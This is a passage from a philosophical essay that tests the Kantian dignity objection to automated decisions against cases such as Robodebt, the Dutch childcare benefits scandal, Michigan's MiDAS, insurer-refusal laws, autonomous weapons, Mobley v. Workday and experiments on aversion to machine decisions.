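When a state pension begins at 67, the official compares the applicant's date of birth with today's date, and she would break the law if she added any judgement of her own. The applicant loses nothing if a computer makes the comparison instead. As Asaro says, no written rule settles every case, since an applicant may come from a village that kept no record of births, but the office can pass such a case to a person without having a person review all the others.

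An official who reads every file might notice that an applicant refused for being a month too young is also about to lose his home, and tell him about another benefit. That is a good reason to employ people in benefits offices, but it gives the applicant no grounds to complain about the refusal, which was still correct.

Fixed rules also protect claimants from officials. In the 1960s, American caseworkers searched the homes of single mothers at night for signs of a man, because a man in the house could end a woman's payments. A woman whose benefit depends only on a published income limit doesn't have to let anyone inspect her life or persuade anyone that she deserves help. Applying one rule to everybody can therefore be a form of recognition respect. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by a Senate committee, lists efficiency, accuracy and consistency among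 the potential benefits of automation, and of these three a Kantian should care most about consistency.

Other decisions do need judgement, such as whether a claimant is too ill to work, whether he had a good reason for leaving his last job, whether he lied on a form or misread it, and whether an operation is medically necessary. Two careful officials could disagree about any of these after reading the same file. A single benefit can involve both kinds of decision. Checking income against a limit is arithmetic, but deciding whose income counts may require judging whether two people are living together as a couple.

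### The German rule

German law makes this distinction. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017 and reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion (*Ermessen*) when the law lets it choose whether to act once the conditions for acting are met. It has a margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) when it must decide whether a vague condition is met and the courts will largely defer to its answer, as they do with exam marks.

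According to Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, the same test applies to notices about the broadcasting fee, a flat charge on every household that is very well suited to automation. Ludwigs and Velling, in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, note that the legislators also made clear that an authority must still investigate the facts when it automates a procedure. German social benefits have their own provision with a looser test, under which a computer may decide unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. European data protection law leaves room for national rules of this kind.

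The German rule allows automation only of decisions that require no judgement, which is the limit suggested by the cash machine example. It therefore permits the correct refusal of the housing claimant. But a government that wants to automate a benefit can satisfy the rule by abolishing the official's discretion, replacing "the authority may reduce the payment" with "the authority must reduce the payment". The legislators have then removed the discretion before the computer is used, and the claimant is worse off than before. Heyns found the same wrong in the mandatory death penalty, and in both cases it can occur without a machine.

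Three well-known failures, with cases on each side of the line, involved false accusations on a large scale, so a critic of automation can cite them without appealing to Kant. Whether they support the Kantian objection depends on what complaint the victims would have had if the decisions had been correct.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and demanded repayment when they did not match. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office had only a total for a longer period, so the system divided it equally across fortnights. As The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains, this averaging reduced human investigation of the discrepancies.

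Suppose that a woman is unemployed from July to December, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. In January she finds a job, and by the end of June she has earned A$26,000. Spread over the 26 fortnights of the year, that is

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

The system therefore calculates that she earned A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, when she earned nothing, and that she owes the government money. Irregular earnings were common among recipients, and Parliament had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage them to take part-time and casual work.

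Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court found in November 2019 that a debt demand based on averaging was unlawful. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions* (2026) reports that a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026, and that the total cost to the government passed A$2.4 billion. Some people went without food because of the debts, and some killed themselves.

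The debts were false and the method was unlawful, which explains almost everything that was wrong here. Carney adds that the government reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to disprove debts for which it had no real evidence. Even a task that looks as rule-bound as checking income against a limit requires someone to establish the income first, and that step may not be mechanical, although applying the limit can be.

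Suppose the government had obtained accurate payslips for every fortnight, and a recipient had received A$900 too much. She would still have had a fair complaint about the letter. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters did not explain how the debts arose. It objects mainly that people therefore could not tell whether a debt was wrong, but a person who does owe money is also entitled to know why. But a human official could have sent an equally unhelpful letter, and a computer could easily have attached the calculation.

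Australian law allows officials to waive a genuine debt in special circumstances, and deciding whether to pursue a woman who has just left a violent husband takes judgement. So even if Robodebt had calculated every debt correctly, it would have involved two decisions, how much a person owed and whether to pursue the debt. The discretion version of the objection applies only to the second.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) drew a similar line. It recommended that staff treat recipients "fairly and with dignity" and consider each person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt. For automated decisions in general, it asked for a clear route to review, an explanation in plain language and published algorithms. It did not ask the government to stop automating. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission found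 the system "extremely rigid", unable to depart from the actions defined for it, and wanted future systems to have "human agency" at their centre. The recommendations would allow automated decisions that a person can effectively challenge, although "human agency" can also be read as a demand for human decisions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For more than a decade, until 2019, it wrongly accused many of them of fraud and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the number whom the state recognises as victims has since grown. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to decide which applications officials should check. The data protection regulator found in 2020 that the authority had unlawfully used applicants'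 nationality, including as an indicator of risk, and later fined it €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month.

The false accusations and the discrimination need no Kantian explanation. The Dutch case is useful here because of a third problem. The authority held that a parent who could not account for part of her costs had no right to any of the allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own contribution might therefore have to return all of it. For years the country's highest administrative court agreed that the law required full repayment. So some of these terrible demands were correct under the law as the courts then understood it.

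Parents in that position had the complaint that the discretion version describes, because nobody would consider whether the rule ought to apply to them. But human officials demanded the money, and human judges upheld the demands. The inquiry also criticised Parliament for passing legislation too harsh to do justice to individual situations. The model mostly affected whom the officials looked at. A computer sending the same demands would have been no more rigid than the officials were.

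The demands were not correct in the stricter sense that applies to the housing claimant, because the rule behind them was unsound. That matters for the German test too. In October 2019 the Dutch court changed its mind and held that the authority could weigh a parent's circumstances when it set the amount to recover, although Parliament hadn't changed the words of the law. Before that ruling, a Dutch official would have said that recovering childcare allowances involved no discretion, and a rule like Germany's would have let the authority automate it. It can take judgement to tell whether a decision needs judgement, and officials are likely to see less need for it when they are in a hurry or short of money.

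### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, went further than either of these, issuing findings of fraud by itself from October 2013 to August 2015. When an employer's records didn't match what a claimant had reported, the system sent the claimant a short online questionnaire and treated him as a fraudster if he didn't reply within ten days. Former claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that many of the questionnaires went to online accounts people had stopped checking, and that the system spread earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. A finding of fraud could bring a penalty of four times the money received, plus interest, which the state took from wages and tax refunds.

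The state's own review found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent) of the 22,427 cases in which the system had made a finding of fraud without any human involvement. The rate of false findings was much lower, but still high, where the state's staff had taken some part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a lawsuit.

Suppose, however, that a claimant really had lied and MiDAS correctly identified the fraud. This differs from a correct refusal on grounds of income because fraud requires intent, so the finding condemns him for his state of mind. It also punishes him, since he has to repay several times what he took. His case is therefore closer to the burglar's sentence, and he can make the same complaint, that the state has presented a finding as its judgement of his conduct when nobody in the state has judged it.

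It is uncertain how much force that complaint has when a proven liar makes it. He may only regret being caught, whether by a person or a machine. But if public blame must come from people, his complaint is valid even though he is guilty. Of the three scandals, only MiDAS would still be open to a serious objection about the machine's role if every decision had been correct. It differs from Robodebt because it formally found that people had been dishonest, whereas a notice of a correctly calculated debt need only state that they owe money.

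### Approvals and denials

Several American states have drawn a different line, based on the result of a decision. Health insurers there often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, and they refuse if they think the treatment isn't medically necessary. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed clinician to make any such refusal and forbids insurers to use software that relies only on data about groups of patients. In September 2025, Texas banned using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". A Nebraska law in force since January 2026 forbids refusals based solely on an algorithm. To prevent reviews in name only, a law in force in Arizona since July 2026 requires the insurer's medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent medical judgement.

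None of these laws requires a clinician to confirm an approval, so an insurer may let a computer approve a hip replacement but needs a person to refuse one.

A pure dignity objection cannot easily explain this difference. If it is wrong for a machine to decide about a person because it cannot recognise her as one, the approved patient has suffered the same wrong as the refused one. The system processed both as data and acted for no reasons in either case. Yet it would be odd for a patient to complain that her insurer agreed to pay for her operation without anyone recognising her as a person.

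Legislators had ordinary reasons for treating refusals and approvals differently. An insurer saves money when it refuses a treatment, so it has a motive to choose software that refuses too much. A wrong refusal can also leave someone in pain or kill her, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer some money. These reasons are about mistakes, so they would not count against a perfect system. But none of the four laws exempts software that is more accurate than doctors, though one might expect such an exemption if mistakes were the only concern. Its absence is weak evidence of a further concern, since legislators often prefer a simple ban to an accuracy test that companies could argue about for years.

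A defender of the objection can accommodate the laws in two ways. One is to say that people are entitled to a human decision only when someone imposes a burden on them. The comparison with driverless cars already suggested a limit of this kind. With this limit, the objection becomes a claim about how people may justify burdens to those who bear them. It doesn't cover a patient who gets what she asked for, because she has no burden that needs justifying.

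The other way applies only to medicine. A doctor who has examined the patient has already recommended the treatment, and an approval lets that recommendation stand, while a refusal overrules it. So the approved patient has still had a decision from a human who knows her. On this reading, even a fairly strict dignity objection could accept automatic approvals. This reasoning would not support automatic approvals of housing benefit, though, because no official has recommended the claimant before the computer processes his form.

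Favourable decisions can harm people too. If a council has one flat and ten applicants, approving one means refusing the other nine, so a computer that makes only favourable decisions has still decided against nine people. The distinction between favourable and unfavourable decisions works for health cover because insurers don't normally have to refuse one patient to pay for another.

### From the benefits office to the battlefield

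Administrative law, the law on how officials use their powers, has a long history of dealing with decisions of this sort. Two international lawyers, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, have applied it to weapons. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, were dissatisfied with a debate in which one side pointed to good results and the other to dignity. Opponents of the weapons appealed to justice and due process without saying why either should apply in war, and the two lawyers wanted to supply the missing reason. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, summarised their argument for diplomats in Geneva:

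1. Most wars today set a powerful army against an armed group in a place without an accountable government, so the army holds power over individuals there much as an executive does over the people it governs.
2. Whoever holds such power must consider each decision in the light of its purpose and of the people it affects, and must not settle the matter in advance.
3. An autonomous weapon follows an algorithm that people settled in advance, and it cannot reflect on its own reasoning.
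4. So states may not leave the final decision to attack to such a weapon.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty in the second step. Considering a person's specific case shows her respect, and officials who cannot adjust to the unexpected will decide badly in the long run. Only the first reason is Kantian. He also finds a trace of the duty in the law of war, which requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

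Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a British case about grants, for the rule against settling matters in advance. The ministry refused to subsidise any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges upheld the refusal, holding that a public authority may adopt a firm rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. A benefits office could meet this modest requirement with a computer and a few officials who read appeals. Lieblich needs a stricter requirement for weapons, because an army has to consider the case before it fires.

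He anticipates the reply that programmers exercise discretion when they design the weapon. He thinks this only restates the problem, since the duty is to consider the case when it arises. He also rejects the idea that the commander's discretion is enough. Either she cannot predict what the weapon will do, or she can predict it only because the weapon is, he thinks, too simple to comply with the law of war. Artillery shells cannot reconsider either, but they land so soon that little can change on the way. Landmines can stay active for years, which he takes as a reason to worry about them.

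Soldiers are not officials, however, and armies train them to obey. A soldier who receives an order is not meant to weigh the matter again, and generally has to refuse only orders that are plainly unlawful. In that respect an infantryman told to fire resembles the clerk in the pension office. Lieblich could answer that the infantryman's commander weighed the matter minutes earlier, and that the infantryman can still see a white flag. That probably distinguishes him from a weapon launched last week, but much less so from one launched a minute ago.

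The third step is conditional in Lieblich's own version, since he objects to autonomous weapons "as long as" they lack the ability to exercise true discretion. Leading AI systems can now examine and revise their own reasoning, so his argument might not apply to a weapon that used one, unless respect for the individual requires that a human do the considering. If it does, administrative law supports the argument less than it seemed to, and the argument depends on the recognition version or the reasons version.

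Lieblich's argument is also weakest for the enemy soldier, who is at the centre of the Kantian objection. Lieblich developed it for civilians, whom a state may come close to governing, but an enemy soldier in uniform is hardly a subject of the army he is fighting. Lieblich replies that armies may attack soldiers because they presume soldiers are threats, so someone must remain ready to notice when a particular soldier isn't. But when the killing is correct, the soldier is a threat and the weapon has identified him as one.

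Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, offer a better argument for him. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but never requires it. They retell George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War of not shooting at a half-dressed man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell would have broken no rule by firing. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon set to attack every lawful target turns a permission into something like a duty, and that both sides lose the sense that things could still turn out differently. They value the freedom to hold fire even when a soldier uses it on a whim.

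A benefits official must refuse a housing claimant whose income is above the limit. Paying him out of sympathy would be unfair to the other applicants, and housing support should not depend on an official's whim. The discretion version of the objection therefore applies to the targeted soldier but not to this claimant. Somebody could have decided against any lawful killing in battle, whereas an official has no choice about correctly refusing a benefit with fixed conditions.

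The same argument supports a rule for the battlefield like the one in the health insurance laws. It counts against a machine that fires but not against one that holds fire, so an army could let a computer call off an attack but still require a person to order one. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that saving many lives could outweigh their objection, and that the objection would be weaker against a weapon designed to show restraint. They doubt that such a design would fully answer it, because the restraint would also be programmed.

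## Does the objection condemn automated hiring?

A benefits official must pay everyone who meets the conditions, but a private employer may reject a well-qualified applicant to hire the owner's nephew. In most of the United States, an employer may lawfully reject someone for almost any reason outside a short list of forbidden ones, such as race, sex, age and disability. The job applicant had no right to the post, and she lost less than the soldier, the burglar or the housing claimant. If the Kantian objection applies to her case, it applies to nearly every decision about a person.

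### What an employer owes an applicant

Employers can still wrong the people they reject in ways that go beyond the rejection itself. An employer who advertises a job he has already filled, to make it look as if he ran a fair competition, uses the applicants as mere means. He takes hours of their time for a purpose they would never have agreed to serve. The recruiter who despised an underqualified candidate's race also wronged her.

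Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect and recognition respect helps to explain this. Hiring is mostly appraisal, and an employer can rank one applicant below another without denying that both are persons. Recognition respect requires him not to deceive applicants, despise them or treat their time as worthless, but it does not require him to appraise them favourably. A computer cannot despise anyone, but an employer who uses one can deceive applicants, for instance by asking for a personal letter and letting them believe that a person will read it. He can correct this by telling them that a computer will read it, so the complaint is about his dishonesty rather than his use of a computer.

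Most hiring also meets neither of the conditions that the driverless car and cash machine examples suggested for the objection: an intended burden and a need for moral judgement. An employer who prefers a stronger candidate does not aim to burden the weaker one, and deciding who would keep the accounts better seldom takes moral judgement.

### Being judged by what other people did

Applicants have another complaint, which Susienka also made on behalf of defendants and patients. The computer judges them by statistics about others.

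Suppose a company trains a model on its staff records to predict who will leave within a year. A hundred applicants have the same profile, with three jobs in the last four years. The model predicts that all of them will leave, so the company rejects them. If hired, 80 would have left and 20 would have stayed. The model had the same information about everyone in the group, so it could not distinguish the 20 from the rest.

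The company might owe those 20 people another question, though it does not owe them a job and cannot owe them a correct prediction, which nobody could have guaranteed. Suppose it asks all 100 applicants why they left their earlier jobs, and learns that 75 resigned and 25 lost their jobs when firms closed. Seventy of the 75 would leave again, but only 10 of the 25 would. If the company now rejects only the 75, it wrongly rejects 5 people instead of 20. More questions might reduce the number further, but each one takes time or money, and some doubt will always remain because whether a person stays depends partly on events that haven't happened and choices she hasn't made.

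The 20 people the model got wrong suffered an ordinary error, however, so the Kantian objection has to be about the other 80. If judging people in this way is disrespectful, the company wronged them too, because it treated all 100 the same. An applicant who would have left can still complain that the company inferred this from what other people did.

Human recruiters also judge applicants by what is generally true of similar people. A recruiter who puts a CV aside because "job-hoppers never stay" is generalising from fewer cases than the model, and has less idea of how often she is wrong. She can't avoid generalising by looking more closely at the person, either. Liu and Liang (2020) point out that supposedly individualised evidence can be just as statistical. If we hear someone call another person "sweetie" and conclude that they are a couple, we rely on the fact that usually only couples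 talk like that. Similarly, a warm reference is evidence about an applicant only because people with warm references usually do well. If judging people this way were wrong in itself, employers could hardly judge anyone.

In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) describes a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket. The child looks for someone in a uniform, assumes that this person works there, and expects help. Nothing else about the person matters to her, and any other employee would have done as well. Nobody thinks she has wronged the stranger.

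### Two accounts of treating people as individuals

If generalising is not the problem, the demand to treat people as individuals must mean something else. Beeghly discusses two proposals. One, which the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggested in 2011, is that we treat someone as an individual if and only if we take account of all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available to us. On this view, the company fails to treat its 100 applicants as individuals if it ignores letters explaining why they changed jobs.

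How much information about applicants is reasonably available depends on cost, which gives machines an advantage. A recruiter with 300 letters will skim most of them, whereas a language model can read them all in full for very little money. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, an employer who could cheaply have a machine read everything, but relies on a hurried person, may be the one who fails to treat applicants as individuals.

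Beeghly objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's account excuses people it should condemn. She imagines a man whose sect has taught him since childhood that gay people are predators. While riding a bus, he passes gay protesters and thinks the worst of them. The more thoroughly the sect has kept other information from him, the better his claim to have used all the information reasonably available to him, yet he obviously does not respect the protesters. This is a good objection to the account as a theory of respect, because Lippert-Rasmussen seems to have described diligence, which a person can show without respecting anyone.

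Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, ties the demand to recognition respect. He argues that we must recognise people as autonomous and as shaping their lives partly through their own choices. He sets two conditions, which Beeghly quotes. First, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy. Second, anyone judging what she will choose must not disparage her ability to make that choice.

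A model that rejected an applicant because people from her postcode tend to resign, without taking account of her ten years with one employer, would fail the first condition. Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes a similar case, in which employers pass over an ambitious young woman because other women her age often give up careers for their families, though she has never considered it. The second condition is easier to meet, because a prediction that an applicant will probably leave allows that she might decide to stay. An employer who thought that women were biologically bound to leave would fail it, because he would be denying that she had any choice.

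Eidelson (2020) later distinguished this demand from a thinner demand for case-by-case decisions. A football manager who adapts his training to each player treats them as individuals in the thin sense, and so does a town that tests every dog instead of banning certain breeds. The purpose is usually to get more decisions right. Eidelson cites a hiring case, *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), in which the transit authority refused to employ anyone taking methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the rule "probably unwise", since some of those people would have made good employees, but upheld it because the rule did not imply disrespect.

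An applicant whom the company correctly rejected has little to complain about in the thin sense. She may still have a complaint in Eidelson's fuller sense if the model ignored everything she had chosen to do. But a recruiter could wrong her in the same way, and a company could build a model that takes her choices into account. Defenders of the recognition version will answer that giving weight to evidence of someone's choices is not the same as recognising her as a chooser. That may be so, but the managers who decide what the model considers can recognise applicants as choosers. If they make it count what applicants have done rather than where they were born, they have shown all of them some respect in advance. Heyns thought that deciding in advance about a category was not enough when people's lives were at stake. It seems enough in hiring, since the company could have given the job to a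 relative of the owner.

### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, the computer scientists Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that before applying such a rule to someone, a decision-maker must take care to rule out that she is an exception, and must take more care the greater the risk of harm. High accuracy is not enough, because it shows only that the rule works well on average. A cursory look is enough if the harm would be slight, but if it would be severe, the decision-maker should presume that she is an exception until confident that she is not.

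Cen and Raghavan propose examining three things: how much harm the decision could do, how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, and how much uncertainty remains. Using more information does not always reduce the uncertainty enough. They imagine someone deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used everything knowable at birth would leave far too much uncertainty to justify confinement.

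A decision-maker can violate this right even when the decision is correct. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes impose the correct sentence, but would still wrong the offenders who received it. The Kantian objection can therefore be based on this right, since it has to apply to correct decisions too. The right leads to different results in the four cases.

- **The soldier.** A model that is right about 80 people in 100 may be good enough for sorting job applications. A weapon that was right about 80 of every 100 people it took for enemy soldiers would kill 20 others, and no army could defend using it. The right requires something close to certainty that the man is a fighter and has not surrendered. A weapon that had established this would have respected the right, but one that hit a lawful target by luck would not.

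- **The burglar.** Two years in prison is a serious harm, so the right requires a careful search for anything that makes the usual sentence unsuitable. It fits risk scores better than sentences, though. Whether she will offend again is uncertain in the way that tomorrow's weather is, but what she deserves is not a prediction. Somebody who thinks that punishment must express the community's blame would still object after the most careful automated search.

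- **The housing claimant.** Legislators chose the income limit, so nobody learned it from data, and his income is either above it or not. The only uncertainty is in establishing his income. Robodebt violated the right at exactly that point, by presuming that nobody's earnings were an exception to the average.

- **The job applicant.** A glance at her file is enough if she can apply elsewhere tomorrow.

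The last result depends on other employers judging her differently. As Cen and Raghavan point out, human recruiters make varied mistakes, so a CV that one dislikes may appeal to another. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) observe that an automated system, unlike any single human decision-maker, applies one set of rules to everyone it reaches. If many employers use the same model and it underrates her, they may all reject her. Each will have done her little harm, but together they may have shut her out of her occupation. That is a serious complaint, but it is about many companies repeating one error. If she really is less qualified than her rivals each time, she has been unlucky, and recruiters reading every file would have rejected her just as often.

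Cen and Raghavan apply the duty to any decision-maker, "whether a machine or machine-aided human", so a machine may do the considering. The right they describe explains why a soldier can demand more care than a job applicant, but it does not support an objection to machines that take enough care.

### Mobley v. Workday

About 88 per cent of companies use some form of AI to screen candidates, according to a 2025 World Economic Forum estimate cited by the law blog Employment Law Worldview. The leading American lawsuit over such screening is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and was rejected for all of them.

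One of these tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills named in a job advertisement, looks for them in the application, and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, and that its customers keep full control and human oversight (Fortune, 2025).

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group. She rejected his claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. In 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim because they had allegedly had to compete "on unequal footing" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications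 through its system in the period concerned, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify a class action in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

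The plaintiffs allege discrimination. They use the absence of a human mainly as evidence, since some rejections arrived within hours, which suggests that nobody had read the application. Judge Lin gave that absence even less importance. Workday argued that its software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation, and she answered that this would not defeat the claim, because software can take part in a decision without making it alone. The Kantian objection depends on a distinction of the kind she had earlier warned against. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes her warning about "an artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers", which she thought might gut the discrimination laws.

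Workday says in its latest filing that the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The company offered this as an argument about causation, but it also bears on dignity. If the company is right, applicants could not tell from the response whether the software had scored them. Silence after a careful application may well be disrespectful, but employers evidently treated applicants this way without the software too.

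One allegation does resemble Eidelson's complaint. According to HR Dive (2026), the plaintiffs say the tools considered employment gaps and medical leave, which can reveal a disability. A system that counts a year of illness as a sign of unreliability treats something that happened to the applicant as if she had chosen it. A court can handle this as disability discrimination without considering whether a machine can respect anyone.

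### American rules on hiring algorithms

Most American rules have the same aim. Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants when they use it. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the records for four years.

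New York City requires employers to notify candidates and obtain an independent audit for bias by race and sex before using certain hiring tools. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The penalty can reach US$1,500 a day for each violation, though state auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

None of these rules gives an applicant a right to have a person decide. Colorado came closer in 2024 with an act that offered an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but in 2025 legislators postponed its start. European data protection law does restrict solely automated rejections, except for decisions necessary for a contract. In California, only a clinician may refuse a treatment on a health insurer's behalf, but the state's hiring rules let a computer reject an applicant if the result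 is not discriminatory. Legislators may simply have heard from more doctors than job-seekers, but we would also expect this difference if human decisions mattered more when the stakes were higher.

### A correct and fair rejection

Suppose an audit finds no discrimination, the applicant really was less qualified than her rivals, and the employer told her a computer would read her application. Little is then left of the objection, as a lottery shows. If forty people are equally qualified for one traineeship, the employer may draw a name from a hat. The hat cannot recognise anyone and has no reasons, but that gives the other thirty-nine no grounds for complaint. A court that drew sentences from a hat would wrong every offender, because each is entitled to a sentence based on what she did. An applicant is not entitled to have the employer act on any particular reasons, as long as it avoids forbidden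 ones, so a machine that has no reasons does not deprive her of anything she could demand.

Some hiring decisions are more like sentencing. If an employer uses software to rate applicants' honesty and tells one of them that she failed, he has accused her of a moral fault, not just preferred someone else. The objection therefore has some force here, for the same reason it does against MiDAS's findings of fraud, and it has more force if he shares the rating with other employers.

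The best remaining argument against automating ordinary rejections is Sparrow's appeal to convention. If most people came to see automated rejection as a mark of contempt, an employer who knew this and used it anyway might express contempt. Experiments would be needed to find out whether applicants do feel insulted. Eidelson accepts that conventions can make an otherwise harmless act disrespectful, but adds that when a convention obstructs something valuable, we have reason to regret it and perhaps to change it. A company that could give every application a full and fair reading by machine would have such a reason.

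## Do people find machine decisions equally disrespectful across these cases?

Sparrow's appeal to convention, for weapons or for hiring, works only if most people feel that using a machine expresses contempt. Skerker and colleagues also started from a feeling, many people's horror at being hunted by a robot. Psychologists have measured reactions to automated decisions in war, courts, hospitals and offices, so we can check whether people recoil more from killing by machine than from the other decisions.

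### What attitudes can show

Widespread revulsion does not make an act wrong. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, though those marriages were not wrong. Sparrow's argument can survive this point because it is about what an act expresses, and a survey could in principle establish that there is a convention about what the act expresses. But the survey would have to show that people object because they think the machine treats its victim with contempt, rather than because they expect it to hit the wrong person.

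Polls show that many people oppose autonomous weapons, but they are less informative about why. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023) cites a survey in which about 55 per cent of American adults opposed the weapons, and Ipsos polls for Human Rights Watch in which about 61 per cent of respondents worldwide did. About two thirds of the opponents in the Ipsos polls agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line, and 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable. Some respondents may simply have been expressing a dislike of war.

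Experiments can better isolate the effect of who decides. Researchers randomly assign people to read either a story in which a human decides or the same story with a machine deciding, so any substantial difference in their answers should come from the change of decider.

### Parole boards, surgeons and colonels

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) compared several kinds of decision in this way. They recruited Americans and Canadians online, about 240 for most of their nine studies. Participants rated on a five-point scale how permissible it was for the human or the machine to make the decision, including whether it was appropriate and whether it should be forbidden.

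| Decision | Human | Machine | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| The same strike, in a story that does not mention compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

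Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. For driving, that is

(4.33 − 2.80) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.6.

By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

People preferred the human in every case, but the preference was no stronger for a lethal drone strike than for parole. This does not establish that people mind automated parole more, because Bigman and Gray tested each decision in a separate study and the details of the story affect the size of the preference. When they ran the drone story again with 459 people, half of whom read that the strike succeeded, people preferred the human by 1.63 points, almost exactly the same as for parole. The parole story also favoured the humans by comparing a "super computer" used for calculations with a committee of legal experts, mental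 health experts and members of the community.

The drone story also differs somewhat from the case the Kantian objection is about. The missile is aimed at a terrorist in a crowded suburb, and even the successful strike injures a few bystanders. People who thought a computer should not make that decision may have been worried about the bystanders rather than the terrorist's dignity. They could also have thought the decision impermissible without finding it disrespectful.

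The participants' views about machine minds are closer to the philosophers' concerns. They rated the parole computer an average of 2.73 out of 5 for its ability to think, plan and communicate, but only 1.20 for its ability to feel such things as pain, guilt and compassion. In both the parole and military stories, these two perceptions statistically accounted for much of the gap in permissibility. Defenders of the recognition version would expect this result, which suggests that people have much the same complaint about the machine in both stories.

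The perceptions may not have caused the aversion, since people who disliked the machine may have rated its mind lower as a result. To change the perception directly, Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of a medical computer, which said either in an expressive voice that it had emotions or in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive voice raised the computer's score for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but the permissibility of letting it decide rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Perhaps 1.95 was still too low to matter, or perhaps people found a machine with feelings creepy.

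### Numbers and people

Personnel decisions provoke a milder reaction. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, told 199 people that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers had picked the workers. On a seven-point scale, the algorithm scored 4.21 for fairness and the managers 4.92, a medium difference (*d* = 0.50). The researchers then described a new personnel process to 1,654 employees of a large private university, who knew their employer was planning changes. There was still a difference between an algorithm and a human team, but it was tiny (*d* = 0.11).

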